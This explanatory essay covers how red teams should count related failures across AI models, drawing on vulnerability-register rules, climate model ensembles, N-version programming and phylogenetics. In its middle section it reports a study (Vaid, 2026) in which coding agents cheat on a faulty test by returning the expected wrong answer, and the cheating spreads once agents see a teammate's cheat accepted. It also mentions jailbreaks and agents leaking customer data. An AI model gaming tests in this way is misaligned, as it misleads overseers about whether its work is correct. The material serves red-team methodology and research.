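If an organisation that assigns vulnerability identifiers finds a flaw in a component it uses, the rules require it to notify the component's supplier. If the supplier can also assign identifiers, it gets the first chance to assign one. Under the same rules, a company that found an inherited weakness in its fine-tuned AI model would report it to the base model's developer. This would stop twenty companies from each registering the same flaw.

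The test of independent fixability transfers less well to AI models. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code and tell whether changing them would affect a second flaw, but nobody can identify a model's faulty weights as confidently. One round of safety training may fix many jailbreaks, partly fix many others and leave the rest. Developers often have to try fixing one weakness to learn whether it can be fixed independently of another. Until they do, the rules favour a single identifier, so a model with many different weaknesses might have very few entries in the register.

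The rules have the opposite effect for closed models. Outsiders seldom know whether two closed models share a base, and when it is unclear whether products share vulnerable code, the rules call for a separate identifier for each product. A flaw found in both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would get two identifiers unless Google revealed that they had inherited it from one base model. A register that follows both defaults may undercount the flaws within each model and overcount them across models.

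When a library's maintainers fix a flaw, each product that uses the library can install the new version. But correcting a base model doesn't fix the models already fine-tuned from it, because they have their own copies of the old weights. Each developer has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base or train the weakness out separately, so one identifier can stand for twenty separate repairs.

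Many jailbreaks might not qualify for a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's rules advise against registering ways round a defence that is "inherently imperfect", unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is arguably an inherently imperfect defence. The rules also forbid deciding on the type of technology alone, so a flaw is not excluded just because it is in an AI model. A flaw that makes an agent reveal one customer's data to another is more likely to qualify, since the register covers breaches of confidentiality.

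*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a separate system for AI, with standard flaw reports and a way to send each report to every developer it might affect. Whoever distributed the reports would see when several developers had the same failure, and could ask whether their models shared a base. To count failures from the reports, they would still need a rule like those in the table.

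### Failures that spread by contact

Family trees and shared code trace failures to something a model inherited, but an agent can also pick up a failure by watching other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent would submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

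When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of these experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the agents had identical weights. As far as descent is concerned they were all equally related, and descent can't explain why some cheated and others did not. In several experiments Vaid planted the record and changed only one feature of it, which rules out the possibility that the cheats merely clustered on hard problems. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. (The rate was already high without a cheat because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.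 That one sentence was enough to make many agents cheat unprompted.)

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Other models reacted differently. After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 also saw an accepted cheat but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

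Unlike an inherited trait, the habit largely stayed within the conversation where it began. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights had not changed, so the fresh agent had little from which to pick up the habit.

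Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous work. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 free to choose. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. A tester who logged those 57 failures as independent would badly overstate how often the model cheats. But some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted agent did not cause all 57 failures.

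Even the study's sample size depends on a counting rule. Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but counts each agent once for every round it played. In one experiment, 408 agents played three rounds each and added 1,224 to the total.

Kish's formula still applies to agents in contact, because it uses the correlation between results, whatever caused it. The unit that shares a failure is the team or network instead of the lineage, and the tester needs a record of which agents saw whose work. Running every agent alone would make the results easier to count, but in Vaid's experiments this would have shown a cheating rate of 7% for a model that cheated in nearly every case once a teammate had got away with it. A red team could use isolated runs to measure how often a model cheats unprompted, and team runs, with each team counted as one unit, to measure how far a cheat spreads.

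## Counting related systems in climate science, software engineering and biology

Climate scientists face much the same problem as red teams. They project global warming with dozens of computer models from research centres around the world, and trust a projection more when the models agree. But the centres borrow one another's code, so two models may agree because they inherited the same mistake.

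### How many climate models are there?

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 was equivalent to. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped the model's errors for each quantity and season. If two models are too wet over the same oceans and too dry over the same land, their rainfall error maps correlate.

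The average correlation between two models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Nearly all the models shared some errors, so Pennell and Reichler averaged the maps and removed the part of each model's errors that followed the average. They then estimated the effective number in two ways.

The first starts from the table of correlations between models and uses its eigenvalues λ, as the Vendi score does:

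(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The first method gave about 7.5 independent models. The second takes pairs of distant places and correlates their errors across the models. If the places have no real connection, these correlations scatter around zero by chance, and they scatter more widely when there are fewer independent models. The actual scatter was about what nine independent models would produce.

When Pennell and Reichler left in the errors common to all the models, the first method gave a count of only three to four. The second method's count hardly changed, because calculating its correlations removes the average anyway. The count therefore depends on the reference, as θ does. Removing the common errors treats them as background, but they still affect anyone who relies on the average projection, because averaging more models doesn't cancel them.

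The eigenvalue formula is the variant of the Vendi score that squares the shares, so it does not give Kish's effective number. For 24 models with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it gives 3.6 and Kish's formula gives 1.9. Only Kish's formula shows how much averaging reduces error. The eigenvalue formula squares the correlations, so it counts two models with opposite errors as related, although their errors would cancel in an average. Two papers that report an "effective number of models" may therefore be using different measures.

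After Pennell and Reichler removed the common errors, nine pairs of climate models still clearly resembled each other, and the models in every pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet dropping six of these close relatives raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Most of the dependence lay outside the obvious families, as it did among the language models that Kim's team and Kohli studied. Twelve climate models chosen at random contained about three-quarters of the information in all 24, and a twenty-fifth would have added only 1% to 1.5%.

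### Shared code and shared error

Other climate scientists have tried to map how models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall. The groups matched many known relationships, such as those between models from the same institution or successive versions of one model. A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors.

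Models' output is an unreliable guide to their ancestry, however. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) describe an experiment in which other researchers built models of water flow from interchangeable parts. Those researchers knew which models shared code, but could not recover the whole family tree from the models' output. Kuma and his co-authors therefore used published descriptions to trace the code of 167 climate models. In the published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), they identify twelve main families and report that models in the same family often have similar climate properties. The last two generations of models gave different estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and weighting the models by family or code partly reconciled them.

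Kuma and colleagues also caution that a centre may have built on another's model because it judged that model to be good, and that reducing the weight of the copies ignores this.

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, treat shared history, similar output and shared error as separate tests of dependence. Similar output is the weakest test, because accurate models of the same planet should produce similar results. Two models with similar results may look like copies even when the observations lie between them, which means their errors have opposite signs. Comparing the models' errors against observations, rather than their outputs, avoids this problem. But separate teams can make the same error because they read the same papers or lack the same data, so a shared error does not prove that two models share code.

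Abramowitz and colleagues cite Julien Boé's finding that sharing even one identical component made two climate models' results measurably closer. But the effect on a particular projection depends on how much that component matters to it, so shared code alone doesn't determine how similar two models' errors will be.

The errors of independent models can correlate because they are measured against the same observation. Suppose a model's result and the observation each vary by chance around the true climate, with the same variance *v*. The model's error is the difference between them, which has a variance of 2*v*. A second model's error includes the same chance variation in the observation, so the two errors have a covariance of *v* and a correlation of *v*/2*v*, or 0.5. Two groups of climate scientists have proposed 0.5 as the expected correlation for independent models in such cases. An automatic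 judge could cause a similar problem for a red team. If it misreads the answers to one prompt, it may mark every model as failing that prompt, which would make the models look more closely related than they are.

Abramowitz and colleagues also report that choosing models by performance alone can produce a worse average than choosing them at random. Kohli found something similar when he kept only the best language model from each developer.

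The climate studies focus on the effective number because climate scientists want to know how much to trust an average. A family tree of models could in principle show how many times a particular error arose, but these studies use it mainly to decide how much weight to give each model.

### Programs that nobody copied

Software engineers have tested whether programs with no common ancestor fail independently. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The programs run side by side and vote, so a mistake in one does no harm unless others make it too. The method's promise of very high reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

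Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

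The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, estimates that there would have been 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

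Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

#### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even when their programmers work separately. For each input, let *d* be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. The programs of two programmers picked at random will both fail on that input with probability *d*². Averaged across all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average *d* plus the variance of *d*. If failures were independent, it would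 equal only the square of the average. The excess of joint failures is therefore the variance of *d*, and failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the remaining 1% causes one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is then 0.1%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on 100 in a million.

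Dividing Eckhardt and Lee's variance by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average failure rate, gives the correlation between two programs' failures, a step they don't take themselves. In the example the correlation is 0.099, which would make twenty programs equivalent to 6.9 independent ones. The calculation has the same form as the one for θ, with hard inputs in place of lineages. A red team therefore can't conclude that models are related from the correlation between their failures. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, because the risk varies from input to input.

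Voting can make errors more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong 65% of the time.

#### Faults are not failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. They define a fault as a piece of text in one particular program, so 45 counts independent origins if the students worked separately. There were fewer failure modes, because about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

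The number of faults that programs share does not reliably predict how often they fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of the programs fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later reported that programs also failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of their code.

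That distinction was central to a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, with too little testing and no proper development standards. In a later UCLA experiment, programmers had written programs in six languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

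Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that they could find no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They added that the UCLA programmers had worked from a 64-page specification that dictated many of the algorithms, leaving little room for the programs to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently.

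Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence itself, because they had measured joint failures. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would reduce such failures, but nobody had run a controlled experiment to test this. Butler and Finelli were more pessimistic. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

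#### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and asked each to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. When those 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

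One geometry mistake was especially common. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

Ron and colleagues report how many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Those counts are possible only if sixteen of the 21 programs that ever failed had the same set of failures, and the other published totals imply that this set contains 419 inputs. Each model wrote at most three programs, so the sixteen must come from at least six models. Sharing an agent system made little difference. Among programs that failed, 65% of pairs from the same system had identical failures, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

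The number of independent failures depends on how they are counted. Counting origins by program gives sixteen, because nobody copied code from one program to another. Counting by model could give as few as six. If the same mistake causes the shared failures in every program, there is one failure mode. On those 419 inputs, running all sixteen programs gives no more protection than running one. The models may also have learned the mistake from the same training text, but a record of who wrote which program would not reveal that.

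Voting still helped on average. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs, and a majority of three failed 131 times. But about a quarter of all possible trios contain at least two of the sixteen, and those trios get all 419 inputs wrong.

### Species and languages with a shared past

Biologists met the problem when they compared species. If twenty species of bird all have long beaks and eat nectar, the two traits seem to go together, but the birds may have inherited both from one ancestor. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace the problem to Francis Galton, who raised it about human societies in 1889. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that species are not independent data, because they share ancestors in a branching tree. Statistical tests that ignore the tree exaggerate how strong the evidence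 is.

Comparisons between languages can produce misleading results. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, discusses a claim that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong across the world, but languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some it runs the other way.

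The first remedy was to choose a sample with few close relatives. Biologists looked for a level of classification, such as the genus, where groups were independent enough to compare. The linguist Matthew Dryer divided the world's languages into five large areas and counted a pattern as significant only if it appeared in all five. A red team could apply the same rule to five model lineages. If each lineage were equally likely to match a prediction or not, all five would match it by chance one time in 32.

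Sampling discards most of the data, and the groups that remain may still share some history. Dryer acknowledged that the whole world might in effect be a single linguistic area. Similarly, separate lineages of AI models may have trained on the same web pages.

Felsenstein's method keeps all the species but analyzes the differences between related species instead of treating each species as a separate data point. Two sister species have the same history until they split, so the difference between them reflects only what happened afterwards. If traits drift at random, that difference is independent of the difference between two sisters elsewhere on the tree. A biologist can therefore test whether the sister with the longer beak also tends to drink more nectar. A red team could compare sibling models in the same way, although developers' deliberate changes are not random drift.

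#### Why more species stop helping

The statistician Cécile Ané proved in 2008 that the effective number of species can have an upper limit, however many species a biologist adds. To see why, suppose a trait drifts at random, so its variance grows in proportion to time. An ancestor gives rise to *k* lineages, and each remains a single species for a time *t* before splitting into many. At present, a total time *T* after the ancestor, a biologist wants to estimate the ancestor's trait.

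Even with unlimited species, the biologist can learn only what the trait was in each lineage when it began to split. The average of those *k* values has a variance proportional to *t*/*k*. For *n* species that had evolved separately from the start, the variance would be proportional to *T*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives a maximum effective number of

*kT* / *t*

If five lineages each stayed single for half the total time before splitting, their species count as at most ten independent ones, however many there are. Two species in the same lineage have a correlation θ of *t*/*T*, which here is 1/2, so Kish's formula limits each lineage to 1/θ, or two, independent species.

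### Four failing models on one tree

Ané's result is about the effective number, but a family tree is also the natural tool for counting origins. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes base model B into two models, P and Q. Other developers then fine-tune P into P1 and P2, and Q into Q1 and Q2. If a jailbreak works on P1, P2, Q1 and Q2, the number of origins depends on where in the tree the weakness arose.

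| B | P | Q | Origins behind the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 1 |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | 2 |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | 3 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | 4 |

(The table leaves out cases in which the weakness disappears and later returns.)

If the team cannot test the three older models, it can still estimate how likely each history is. Suppose 10% of base models have the weakness, and each round of fine-tuning has a 5% chance of introducing it and a 20% chance of removing it. The chance that all four of the last models fail is 0.26 if B has the weakness and 0.0012 if it does not. Weighting these by the 10% and 90% chances for B gives a 96% probability that B had the weakness, in which case all four failures almost certainly have a single origin.

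Now suppose the team obtains B after all, and it passes. The probability of two origins is then 87%, and the probability of three is 13%. The four findings are unchanged, but one extra test has raised the most likely number of origins from one to two. The number of failure modes is still one because it depends on the testers' rule, not on the tree.

A tree also helps a team looking for the cause of a failure avoid counting one event as many. However, Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn warned in 2015 that common tests for whether two traits evolve together can lead to this mistake even when they use the tree. For example, all of the thousands of mammal species have hair and three bones in the middle ear. If each trait arose only once, in the ancestors of mammals, those species together are a single piece of evidence that the two traits are connected.

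Suppose, similarly, that the developer of base model P trained it on customer-service transcripts and the developer of base model Q did not. Twenty descendants of P leak private data, and twenty descendants of Q do not. Under a standard test that treats the forty models as independent, the chance of such a clean split is one in 138 billion. But if P leaks and Q does not, all forty results may have come from a single difference between P and Q, which could be the transcripts or anything else that P's developer did differently.

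Biologists usually cannot rerun evolution to find out what caused a trait, but a red team with access to B could fine-tune it several times with the transcripts and several times without them. The leak could arise anew in each run, so ten runs could give better evidence about its cause than the forty descendants.
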